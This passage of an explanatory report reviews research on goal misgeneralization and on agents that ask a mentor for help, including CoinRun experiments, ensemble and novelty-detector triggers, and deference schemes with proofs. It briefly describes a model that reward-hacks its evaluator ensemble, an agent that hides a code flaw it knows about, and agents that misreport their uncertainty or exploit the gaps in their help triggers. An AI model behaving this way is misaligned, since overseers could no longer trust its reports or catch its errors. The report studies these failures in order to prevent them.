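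Large changes can be easy to notice. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports a test in which researchers degraded the brain scans given to networks that outline tumours. A single network's confidence barely changed, but disagreement among three networks trained with different seeds rose by up to about 31% under severe blur. Blur affects the whole image, whereas moving a coin changes only a small part of what the agent sees.

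Disagreement between networks doesn't directly measure novelty either. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble doesn't explicitly compare new inputs with its training inputs. The networks may respond similarly to an unfamiliar input, so researchers have to check by experiment whether disagreement rises on such inputs.

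### Networks that share a mistake

An ensemble might reveal a conflict between goals that a single network would not, since some members may have learned the other goal. Suppose each network independently has a 98% chance of learning to seek the exit and a 2% chance of learning to seek the coin. The probability that five networks all seek the exit is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, so the ensemble would usually show no disagreement. With fifty networks, the probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. An ensemble would need 149 networks to have a 95% chance of including at least one that seeks the coin.

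The trigger must also fire when even one network disagrees. If it fires only when fewer than 95% of fifty networks favour turning right, at least three must have learned to seek the coin, and the chance of that is about 8%. Adding more networks eventually makes this trigger even less likely to fire, because the share that favours turning right approaches 98%.

Ensembles do much better when training is less one-sided. If each network were equally likely to learn either goal, all five networks in an ensemble would agree only one time in sixteen. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made their agents choose between red and green lines, the agents split roughly evenly, so a small ensemble could probably have exposed that ambiguity. It would be far less likely to expose the unusual preference for white gems that they found in one agent out of 512, because a group of five would include such an agent only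 about 1% of the time.

These calculations assume that the networks are independent. For judges whose errors are correlated, Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula. When the scores of J judges are averaged, and their errors are equally variable with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. If ρ is 0.9, five judges are equivalent to about 1.09 independent ones, and fifty to about 1.11. With positive correlation, adding judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.11 here.

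Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that a shared error can also be counted as aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from chance. They trained an ensemble to fit a curve with a difficult stretch where the data contained almost no noise. The networks missed the true curve there because of regularization, which keeps training from fitting the data too closely. In that stretch, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low, while its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high. A help trigger designed to ignore aleatoric uncertainty would have discarded the only sign of the error.

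*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error into two components. The visible component is the part that disappears when several models' predictions are combined. For one way of combining them, it equals a measure of the models' disagreement. The invisible component is the avoidable error that remains, including errors that all the models share.

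Their results are partly encouraging for ensembles. On their fitted curves for publicly available models, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the visible component of the error by about 24–37% and the invisible component by about 42–53%, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the remaining error in larger models. But they attribute the invisible component largely to models being too small to capture the patterns in text. A wrong goal that earns full reward is a different kind of error, and there is no obvious reason a larger network would correct it.

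Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree much less if they share more of their training before developers train them separately. Making several variants of one trained model takes less compute than training several from scratch, but if the shared model already favours the proxy goal, its variants are likely to favour it too.

An experiment in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when an ensemble relies on a spurious feature. Ensembles of three networks learned to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three groups. In some versions, the researchers coloured the training images by group, so the networks could use colour instead of shape. They then tested the networks on ordinary images of zeros, which had not appeared in training.

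When colour had been a reliable guide in training, the networks were usually almost certain of their answers but contradicted one another. An agent that asks for help when its networks disagree would have asked here, which counts against the argument that it would stay silent. But the misleading colour was absent from this test, so the networks had no common cue to follow. In the corridor, the exit is still there, so every network that has learned to seek it can turn the same way without triggering a request for help.

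The disagreement also depended on how prominent the feature was. It was weaker when the researchers coloured a single pixel instead of the whole image. If every training image had the coloured pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that networks can all learn the same spurious rule and never disagree.

Different models in an ensemble can share weaknesses, and an agent can learn to exploit them during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on maths problems, using the combined judgement of several models as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but later fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. If an ensemble decides when an agent should ask for help, an agent rewarded for asking less might learn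 to exploit its gaps in a similar way, though the experiment did not test this.

### Three agents that do not ask

Three agents may all turn right at the junction without asking, for quite different reasons.

An agent pursuing the wrong goal in CoinRun may be confident because it has no representation of the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this was true of their agent, and they attribute it to PPO's failure to capture parts of the world that don't immediately affect reward. If so, no score computed from the agent's internal state can respond to the coin, whatever the threshold. A separate detector that examines the original image might still detect it. Hilton and colleagues found a feature that responded to coins in their own CoinRun network, so the problem isn't inevitable.

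Another agent represents the coin but is certain that the exit is the goal, so it treats the coin as irrelevant. A novelty detector applied to the agent's internal state might fire, but the agent's action probabilities give no warning. Better perception wouldn't solve the problem. The agent would have to keep considering the coin a possible goal, as agents in some theoretical schemes do.

The remaining agent knows that the developers wanted the coin and heads for the exit anyway. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example of how an agent could know the right answer without acting on it. Developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals conflict when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot. An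 agent that predicts the engineer's label might know about the flaw and still call the code correct. It isn't missing any information that it could ask for, and admitting the conflict would not serve its goal.

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he intends asking for help to be part of training, which may continue after deployment, rather than a way to catch such agents once they are deployed. The aim is to design an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and therefore has a reason to ask, because the answer will tell it more about what it is supposed to do.

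For this to work, the agent must become uncertain before it settles on a goal, or later training must be able to make it doubt that goal. Reward in the ambiguous corridors can't do either, because an agent that is certain the goal is the exit and an agent that also considers the coin both turn right, ask nothing and earn the same reward.

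## Experiments on asking for help in CoinRun and Maze

CoinRun is convenient for testing these arguments because its agent reliably runs past a moved coin. Trinh and colleagues believe they were the first to study whether asking for help can reduce this kind of failure. They used PPO to train an agent on ordinary levels and a mentor on levels with moved coins. The agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins under each ask trigger. It earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for any failure, such as hitting a monster or running out of time.

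If a trigger fires at every step, the mentor plays the whole game, so a high reward is hard to interpret without knowing how much help the agent received. The researchers recorded the ask-for-help percentage, the share of steps on which the agent asks, and repeated each test with many thresholds. This gave them a curve of average reward against ask-for-help percentage for each trigger. Where one trigger's curve lies above another's, the agent using the first trigger collects more coins with the same amount of help.

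Small gaps between the curves may be due to chance. If the agent reaches the coin in 80% of 1,000 levels with a given trigger, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

### Hesitation at the far wall

Trinh and colleagues first tried five scores based on the agent's choice of action. Suppose the agent gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04:

- The maximum probability is 0.90, and the agent asks when this number is too low.
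- The sampled probability belongs to the action the agent has just drawn at random. It is usually 0.90 here, but it is 0.04 if the agent happens to draw the least likely action, and a low value again triggers a request.
- The entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and the agent asks when it is too high. It is about 0.39 here (with natural logarithms) and would be about 1.08 for probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.
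- The maximum logit and the sampled logit work like the first two scores but use the network's raw outputs, called logits, before it converts them to probabilities. The conversion depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 3, 0 and −1. The maximum logit is 5 in one case and 3 in the other.

With each of the five triggers, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly. This improvement is only weak evidence that the requests were well timed. The mentor has learned to look for moved coins, so replacing some of the agent's actions with the mentor's will probably help even if the timing is poor.

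The agent asked for help at the wrong times. When the researchers examined individual levels, they found that it rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level. It asked mostly after passing the coin, at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may be reacting to the missing coin and to the level not ending as expected. A simpler possibility is that the agent hesitates because it is in an unfamiliar position, not because two goals conflict. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had little practice at standing there with nothing left to do.

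How often the agent asked for help is another hint that moving the coin had little effect on its confidence. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on about 20% of steps on levels with moved coins, as it would on ordinary levels, and the same held for other percentiles. If moving the coin had made the agent much less confident overall, it would have asked more often.

### Novelty detectors and random requests

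Since the agent's actions gave no early warning, Trinh and colleagues used a novelty detector called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). This separate neural network trains only on ordinary inputs. It turns each input x into a point φ(x), and training packs these points into the smallest possible ball around a centre c. A new input's score is its distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖. If 95% of ordinary inputs score 2 or less, a threshold of 2 makes the agent ask for help on about 5% of ordinary steps, and more often when its inputs are strange enough to score above 2.

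One version of the detector used the game image, and the other used the agent's own features, which are the numbers in the last layer of its network before the output. The feature version clearly outperformed the five action-based scores, while the image version outperformed them only slightly. The researchers suggest this is because a coin covers very few pixels compared with the ground, the monsters and the background pattern, all of which vary from level to level.

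The researchers then tested a random baseline, in which the agent asked for help with the same fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. It did significantly better than the action-based scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. The version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features came closest to the random baseline, but the researchers found no correlation between this version's requests and the appearance of the coin. Like the random requests, they were spread throughout the level instead of concentrated at the end.

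Random requests can help because the mentor is likely to act at least once while the agent is near the coin. If the agent takes ten steps to pass the coin and asks for help at random on 20% of steps, the chance that the mentor chooses at least one of those ten actions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One action may not be enough to change the agent's course, but with a trigger that requests help only at the wall, the mentor can't act while the coin is close.

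Trinh and colleagues answer "mostly yes" to their question of whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, though they acknowledge substantial weaknesses. A capable mentor improves the results, but the experiments did not show that any trigger detected when the mentor was needed better than the random baseline, which ignores the game.

### Two reference policies trained on the test levels

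Random asking might have done well because no trigger could do much better. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies, which they call skylines, directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a skyline chose between the agent's action and the mentor's, and it learned through PPO which choice led to reward. One skyline received the image of the game, while the other received only the agent's features. Neither could be used in practice, because designers who could train on the deployment levels could train the agent there instead.

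Both triggers did far better than all the others, including random asking. They even outperformed the mentor playing alone on the kind of level it had trained on. The mentor is imperfect, so a good combination of agent and mentor can do better than the mentor alone by using each where it is stronger.

The two policies asked for help in different places:

| What the reference policy saw | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
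|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The policy that saw the image consistently asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that saw the features tended to ask near ledges, where the mentor could decide whether to jump and how far. The coin was on a ledge in many of the levels used to train the reference policies, so asking near ledges was a good strategy even for a policy that could not detect coins.

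Based on this evidence, Trinh and colleagues suggest that their agent has no representation of the coin. This would also explain why the action-based scores failed, since the network computes its action probabilities from these features.

The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the features fail to represent the coin. A policy can ignore information in its features, especially if ledges already earn it plenty of reward. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict, from the features alone, whether a coin is in view. If it did no better than chance, the evidence would be much stronger.

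The policy that saw the features asked for help less than half as often when a coin was present. Scenes with coins may differ in other ways, such as how many ledges are nearby, or the features may carry a little information about the coin after all. The overall percentages can't distinguish these explanations.

A gap in one layer also doesn't mean that the whole network cannot detect coins. An earlier layer could detect the coin and later layers could discard that information as irrelevant to the choice of action. The researchers attribute the gap to PPO, but the experiment covered only one game and one training algorithm, and Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network did respond to coins.

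Deep SVDD and the better-informed reference policy both received the image, including the coin, but only the reference policy asked for help at the right moment. It had earned rewards on levels with moved coins, so it could learn that a coin in the middle mattered. Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, learned only from ordinary levels, and nothing in those levels makes the position of a small yellow object more important than a new arrangement of blocks.

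The policy that saw the features scored very well while apparently ignoring the coin, the one object that separates the intended goal from the proxy goal. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a trigger detects situations where the two goals differ. Trinh and colleagues got much better evidence here by measuring requests separately with and without the coin.

### A mentor that keeps control

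In the 2024 experiments, the mentor chose one action per request and then gave control back. Trinh and colleagues noted that switching back and forth like this is burdensome and unrealistic, and proposed longer periods of help as future work. In a follow-up, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* by Czempin, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2026), the mentor plays the rest of the level after a single request. Plaut, who worked on both studies, describes the follow-up in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* and argues that in high-stakes applications the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

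The two best triggers were simple. One asked for help when the maximum action probability fell below a threshold, and the other, called Heuristic, asked with a fixed probability at every step. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand the whole level to the mentor.

Random handover at the start is a useful baseline because its expected reward is easy to calculate. If the agent alone averages a reward of a, the mentor alone averages b, and the agent hands over a proportion p of the levels, the expected reward is (1 − p)a + pb. Plotted against p, this is a straight line from the agent's average reward to the mentor's. A trigger has to pick out the levels where the mentor makes the most difference to score above this line. An ensemble that stays on or below it either chooses levels no better than at random, or chooses good levels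 but hands them over too late for the mentor to make full use of them.

The agents had little room to improve. Plaut's graph covers average returns from 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin is worth 10, as it was in 2024, even an agent that never asks for help appears to collect it in roughly four-fifths of the levels, well above the share in Armstrong and colleagues' tests. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

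It would be easy to read the two studies as contradicting each other, since the 2024 study found that maximum probability lost to random asking and the 2026 study ranks it among the best triggers. But they use the word "random" for different rules:

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a request, the mentor controls | One step | The rest of the level |
| Asking with a fixed chance at every step is called | Random | Heuristic |
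| Asking with a fixed chance at the start of a level is called | (not tested) | Random |
| Maximum probability compared with a fixed chance at every step | Clearly worse | Both among the best two |
| Deep SVDD compared with the study's "random" | About equal | No better |

The same rule thus beat the action-based scores in 2024 and did best in 2026. Deep SVDD's results look similar in the two studies, but in 2026 it failed to beat a weaker method.

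The longer handover probably helped the maximum probability method. When the mentor controls only one step, it may move the agent away from the wall to a place where the agent is confident again, and the agent then runs back. The agent can make many requests this way without getting any closer to the coin. When the mentor keeps control, one request at the wall is enough for the mentor to turn around and get the coin, if the terrain and the remaining time allow. Late requests became more useful, but these results don't show that the agent asked any earlier.

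The ensembles may have failed because networks trained on the same levels share the same mistake. Plaut offers a broader explanation, which is that researchers have mostly developed methods for detecting distribution shift on other kinds of change. He suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is subtler than the changes these methods usually have to detect.

Newer tests for agents still focus on other changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine types of anomaly in LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The anomalies include disturbed observations, delays, gradual drift and altered dynamics. Several detectors identified disturbed observations and sudden regime changes with high accuracy, but delayed observations and dynamics that changed with the agent's actions remained difficult to detect.

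Some of these detectors would not react to the moved coin in CoinRun. One learns to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and gives a higher score when the prediction is wrong. Moving the coin doesn't change how running, jumping and falling work, so the predictions could remain accurate until the agent reaches the wall. A detector that is good at finding faults in an agent's sensors or surroundings can therefore still miss a change in what the agent should do.

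The follow-up also covers Maze, the game in which a mouse learns to find cheese that is always near the upper right corner. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Hubinger proposed in 2019 using a location as the proxy goal in a navigation task, and Langosco and colleagues later built the game. The finding that a simple heuristic outperforms sophisticated detectors comes from both games, but the researchers have published separate results only for CoinRun. Plaut lists the paper as under submission and available on request.

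The per-step rule could well have the same advantage in Maze. If the level continues after the mouse reaches a corner with no cheese, every further step is another chance to ask for help. This is a guess without the figures, though, so Maze does not yet provide independent support for the CoinRun results.

### Why a fixed chance at every step works

If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked at least once by step n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, this is about 39% by step 50 and 87% by step 200. The agent is therefore more likely to ask in levels that last longer, even though the rule uses no information about the coin, the wall or the agent's confidence. In CoinRun, levels tend to last longer when the agent has missed the coin.

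A made-up set of 100 levels shows how large the effect can be. In 80 of them, the agent runs into the coin after 50 steps. In the other 20, it misses the coin and stays at the wall until the 1,000-step limit unless the mentor takes over. The table's last column shows in how many of those 20 levels the agent would get help if it made the same total number of requests but chose the levels at random.

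| Chance of asking at each step | Needless requests (80 levels) | Useful requests (20 levels) | Useful requests if levels were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 13 | 3 |

At 0.1% a step, the rule helps with about four times as many of the difficult levels as random selection would. The lower rate is more selective because most short levels end before the agent asks for help. But it also misses seven of the levels that need help, and some of its requests will come too close to the time limit to help. Designers can adjust q to balance selectivity against missed and late requests.

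Plaut describes the reasoning behind the rule as roughly that of someone who has worked on a task for a while without solving it and decides to ask for help. This is sensible, but it depends on an observable sign of failure, which here is that the level hasn't ended. The agent doesn't detect that the coin and the wall call for different actions. It passes the coin as confidently as before and eventually asks the mentor for help because enough time has passed.

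The same rule seems to have worked for a different reason in 2024. Control returned to the agent after every request, so a long level did not lead to a permanent handover. The rule instead helped by spreading the mentor's actions over the whole level, including the part near the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected. Their explanation would need to be changed before it could be applied to the later study.

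Elapsed time can also confound tests of more elaborate triggers. If a trigger's score merely rises as a level goes on, the agent would ask for help more often in failed levels, and the trigger could appear to detect the moved coin. Mittag and colleagues guard against a similar error by comparing scores after an anomaly begins with scores from the same time steps in undisturbed runs. A comparable check in CoinRun would compare scores at the same step number in ordinary levels and levels with moved coins. If the score were higher when the coin is in the middle, the trigger would be responding to more than elapsed time.

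### If reaching the wall did harm

The per-step rule works in CoinRun only because reaching the wall does no damage. The agent loses some time, but the coin stays where it was and the mentor can still go back for it. Plaut points out that an agent whose wrong goal is actively harmful would be more worrying, and suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal.

That version would have none of the long levels that make the rule effective. Suppose the agent either gets the coin or dies at the wall by step 50. If it asked with a 1% chance at each step, the mentor would take over before then in only about 39% of levels. Raising that to 95% would require a per-step chance, q, of about 5.8%. But the agent would also ask in 95% of the 50-step levels it could have completed alone. Handing 95% of levels to the mentor at the start would take no more requests, and the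 mentor would never arrive one step before the wall.

The action-based scores would have the same problem if their requests still clustered at the wall, because the agent would be asking for help after the fatal mistake. In the harmful version, a trigger has to prompt the request before the agent reaches the wall, while it still has a choice and no failure is visible. In these experiments, only the reference policy that saw the image clearly did this, and it had learned what to look for from rewards on the test levels.

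## Deference schemes with proofs and the assumptions they need

In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues found no usable trigger that reliably made the agent ask for help as it reached the moved coin. Other researchers have proved that certain idealized agents ask in time, or that they come to act about as well as their mentor while asking less and less often.

These proofs are consistent with the argument that an agent pursuing the exit will turn right without asking, because they don't assume all of its premises. Some of the agents in the proofs keep a list of rival hypotheses instead of settling on one goal. Others measure how far a new situation is from those in which the mentor has already helped, and choosing the right distance requires knowledge that the training data don't contain.

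### Asking whenever two hypotheses disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight areas of research on aligning learning systems with their operators' interests. One is inductive ambiguity identification, which means detecting when the training data leave the right answer open in a new case, so that the system can ask. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about this agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approaches the problem through a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows").

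*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct. Inputs arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner must either answer or ask for the correct answer. It gets no feedback unless it asks. The run fails if any answer is wrong, and the number of questions must have a limit. An adversary may choose the inputs, so a learner that meets these conditions can handle any distribution shift.

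When the set of hypotheses is finite and the mentor's answers are free of error, a simple procedure called the enumeration algorithm is enough:

1. Work out which answer each remaining hypothesis gives for the current input.
2. If they all give the same answer, use it.
3. If they differ, ask, then delete every hypothesis that gave a different answer from the mentor's.

The learner asks the mentor only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer rules out at least one of them. Because the correct hypothesis is never ruled out, a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. When the remaining hypotheses all agree, the learner answers without asking, and it is right because the correct hypothesis is among them.

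In the T-shaped corridor, the set might contain three rules: turn towards the coin, turn towards the exit, and always turn right.

| Corridor | Coin rule | Exit rule | "Always right" | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin right, exit right | Right | Right | Right | Turns right without asking |
| Coin left, exit right | Left | Right | Right | Asks, then deletes the two rules that gave "right" |
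| The same corridor again | Left | Deleted | Deleted | Turns left without asking |

The agent asks once, at the junction, before it turns.

The number of questions depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of possible situations. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular customer always starts a fight unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. The learner sees who is present and has to predict whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorized outcomes might have to ask about every one. But there are only 90 hypotheses, one for each way to pick a troublemaker and a peacemaker from ten people, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 questions.

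A learner can also handle some infinite sets of hypotheses. In another example from Li and colleagues, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a small network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the agent knows that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit both observations. An agent that settled on them would take the same route forever at a cost of 13, although another route costs 12.

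A more careful agent works out which costs the data determine. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because subtracting one known road's features from the other's gives those features. No combination of the known roads' features gives (0, 0, 1), so the data don't determine that road's cost and the agent should find it out.

The same check works at the junction. Let c be the value of reaching the coin and e that of reaching the exit. Every training corridor gives the agent the same equation, c + e = 1. Turning left is worth c and turning right is worth e, but the equation doesn't determine either value, so the agent asks. If it learns that reaching the coin alone is worth 1, it can work out that reaching the exit alone is worth 0.

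All of this requires the correct hypothesis to be in the set. Suppose the designers leave out the coin rule. The exit rule and "always right" agree at the junction, so the agent turns right without asking. The enumeration algorithm can sometimes reveal such an omission, because a mentor's answer that matches none of the hypotheses empties the set. But the mentor answers only when asked, and here the agent doesn't ask.

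### The cost of never guessing

Keeping every hypothesis that fits the data can make an agent ask for help constantly. Suppose the set contains the intended goal and 20 proxy goals, and in deployment each proxy leads to the intended action in 90% of situations, independently of the others. All 20 lead to that action in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of situations, so an agent that asks whenever the goals disagree will at first ask in about 88% of them.

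The rate falls as the mentor's answers eliminate proxies:

| Situation in deployment | Average number of proxies left | Chance that the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 88% |
| 10th | 7.7 | 55% |
| 20th | 2.7 | 24% |
| 30th | 0.9 | 9% |

The agent asks roughly 13 questions on average, fewer than the maximum of 20 because one answer often eliminates several proxies. More than half of them come in the first ten situations. With 200 proxies of the same kind, the agent would at first ask in almost every situation.

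Real proxies are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to agree, the agent asks for help less often, but leaving the intended goal out of the set becomes more dangerous. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the set contains only four independent proxies, which are all wrong together in one situation in 10,000. The agent will almost always ask when it is about to make a mistake. But "go to the exit", "go to the right-hand wall" and "always turn right" are all wrong together whenever the coin is on the left, so an agent with only these three goals would make that mistake every time without asking.

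For some kinds of rule, the ban on wrong answers can force an agent to ask a huge number of questions. Suppose an agent may open a door only when certain lights are on, but doesn't know which of n lights matter. If mistakes are allowed, it can keep the door shut whenever it is unsure, and Li and colleagues note that this kind of learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that may never be wrong can need a number of questions that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2). With 40 lights, 2^(n/2) is about a million, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the first learner.

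If keeping the door shut by mistake does no harm, the designers can make it the agent's default and avoid nearly all of those questions. The corridor has no safe default, because either turn could be the harmful one.

If the mentor turns right at the junction by mistake, the enumeration algorithm permanently deletes the coin rule. Li and colleagues have methods for handling noisy answers, but these need many more questions. For example, estimating a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 questions.

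### Dropping the unlikely hypotheses

An agent can ask less by ignoring hypotheses it considers very unlikely. If it ignores 16 of the 20 proxies, the remaining four all match the intended goal in 66% of situations, so the agent starts by asking in the other 34%, down from 88%. But it may also ignore the intended goal.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse an agent that drops hypotheses in this way while it learns to act like its mentor. It starts with a list of models of the mentor, each of which gives a probability for every action the mentor might take next. Each model also has a starting weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the mentor act. At each step, the agent does the following:

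1. It ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. It uses the leftover probability to ask the mentor.

Suppose one kept model assigns probability 0.9 to turning right and 0.1 to turning left, while another assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, so it turns right with probability 0.2, turns left with probability 0.1 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. If every kept model assigns probability 1 to a single action, the agent asks exactly when the predictions differ, as the enumeration algorithm does.

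In the corridor, the model in which the mentor heads for the exit has a weight of 0.98, and the model in which the mentor heads for the coin has a weight of 0.02. These are the invented odds used earlier for a small doubt at the junction. The agent keeps the coin model if α is 0.02 or less.

| α | Models kept | With the coin on the right | With the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Exit and coin | Turns right | Asks |
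| 0.05 | Exit only | Turns right | Turns right without asking |

A 2% weight is enough to make the agent ask every time, provided it is above the cutoff set by α. Further ambiguous training doesn't change the odds, so whether the agent asks depends on the starting weights and α.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent keeps the true model of the mentor at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. If w is 0.02 and α is 0.0002, this probability is at least 99%. They also prove that the agent's chance of asking tends to zero, and that while it keeps the true model, its behaviour comes to match the mentor's. These results hold for an agent that learns in a single run, without resets.

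Another theorem shows that if a bad event would have been extremely unlikely with the mentor in control, it stays unlikely when the agent takes over, provided the agent keeps the true model and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The numerical bound is very weak, though. With two actions and the values above for α and w, a bound over 100 steps is informative only for events that the mentor would cause with a probability below about 1 in 10^600,000. In practice, this covers little except what the mentor would never do. The theorem helps in the corridor because the mentor would never turn away from the coin.

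The agent can perform far better than its bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency where the mentor recommended restaurants to three clients, and a client would leave if there was strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed their tastes. The agent had about half a million models of the mentor and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked on average 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, and the agent asked in about 4% of those. But the agent's models included the true one and it saw the mentor make informative choices, and neither is guaranteed when the training data are ambiguous.

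In theory, the list could contain every program that predicts the mentor's actions within a certain time limit, with shorter programs given more weight. If each extra bit halves the weight and the coin program is ten bits longer than the exit program, the coin program starts with about a thousandth of the exit program's weight. To be safe, α should then be a few orders of magnitude lower than that. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the designers don't know which program describes their mentor. Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on estimating w, and they accept that in many settings no model on the list will match the mentor exactly.

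They suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for the first N steps, since this usually eliminates many wrong models. They add that these steps don't help much if most models behave very similarly during them. The ambiguous corridors are an extreme case of this similarity.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a related agent that seeks reward instead of imitating the mentor. Its hypotheses are world models that predict the agent's observations and rewards. The agent takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. That lowest expected reward is called the pessimistic value.

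To decide whether to defer, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to their weights, then calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

We can treat the corridor as a single choice, with a weight of 0.98 on a world that rewards reaching the exit and 0.02 on one that rewards reaching the coin. The coin is on the left.

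- If β is 0.95, the exit world alone has enough weight. Turning right has a pessimistic value of 1, no mentor could do better, and the agent turns right without asking.
- If β is 0.99, the agent keeps both worlds. Turning right earns nothing in the coin world and turning left earns nothing in the exit world, so the pessimistic value is zero and the agent asks.

This calculation assigns a reward of 0 to a wrong turn, but Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. If a wrong turn earns 0.1, both arms have a worst case of 0.1, and the rule for a pessimistic value of zero no longer applies. The agent then asks less than half the time if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. When it doesn't ask, nothing in these two models favours the correct arm.

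The protection in their main safety theorem comes from a different kind of model. For any event that has never happened, one such model matches the real world until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish this model from the true one before the event. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model, any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will choose another plan or, if every plan has a value of zero, defer to the mentor.

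In training, the agent has never turned left or right while the coin was on the left, so either turn could be a disaster. An agent that takes both possibilities seriously has no acceptable way to turn, so it asks the mentor. Once the mentor has gone left and the reward has continued, the agent can rule out disaster for that turn and go left by itself.

Under the theorem, the probability that the agent will never be the one to cause the event for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/v, where v is the starting weight of the world in which the event leads to disaster. If v is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 to guarantee a probability of 99%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but they need a set of models that includes the real world and its disastrous versions. The set has to cover every event that a program can recognize within certain limits of time and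 memory.

This breadth also makes the agent ask often. If all the walls so far have been grey, walking past a blue one is unprecedented, and an agent with β close to 1 may ask the mentor to go first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they give no limit on how long either takes.

The pessimistic agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whereas a faithful imitator would keep choosing it half the time. To learn this, the agent must keep receiving correct rewards after deployment, which the imitator doesn't need.

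### Asking when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of distance between situations instead of Bayesian weights. Each of the agent's actions has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the product of these chances is the probability that the agent never makes one. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

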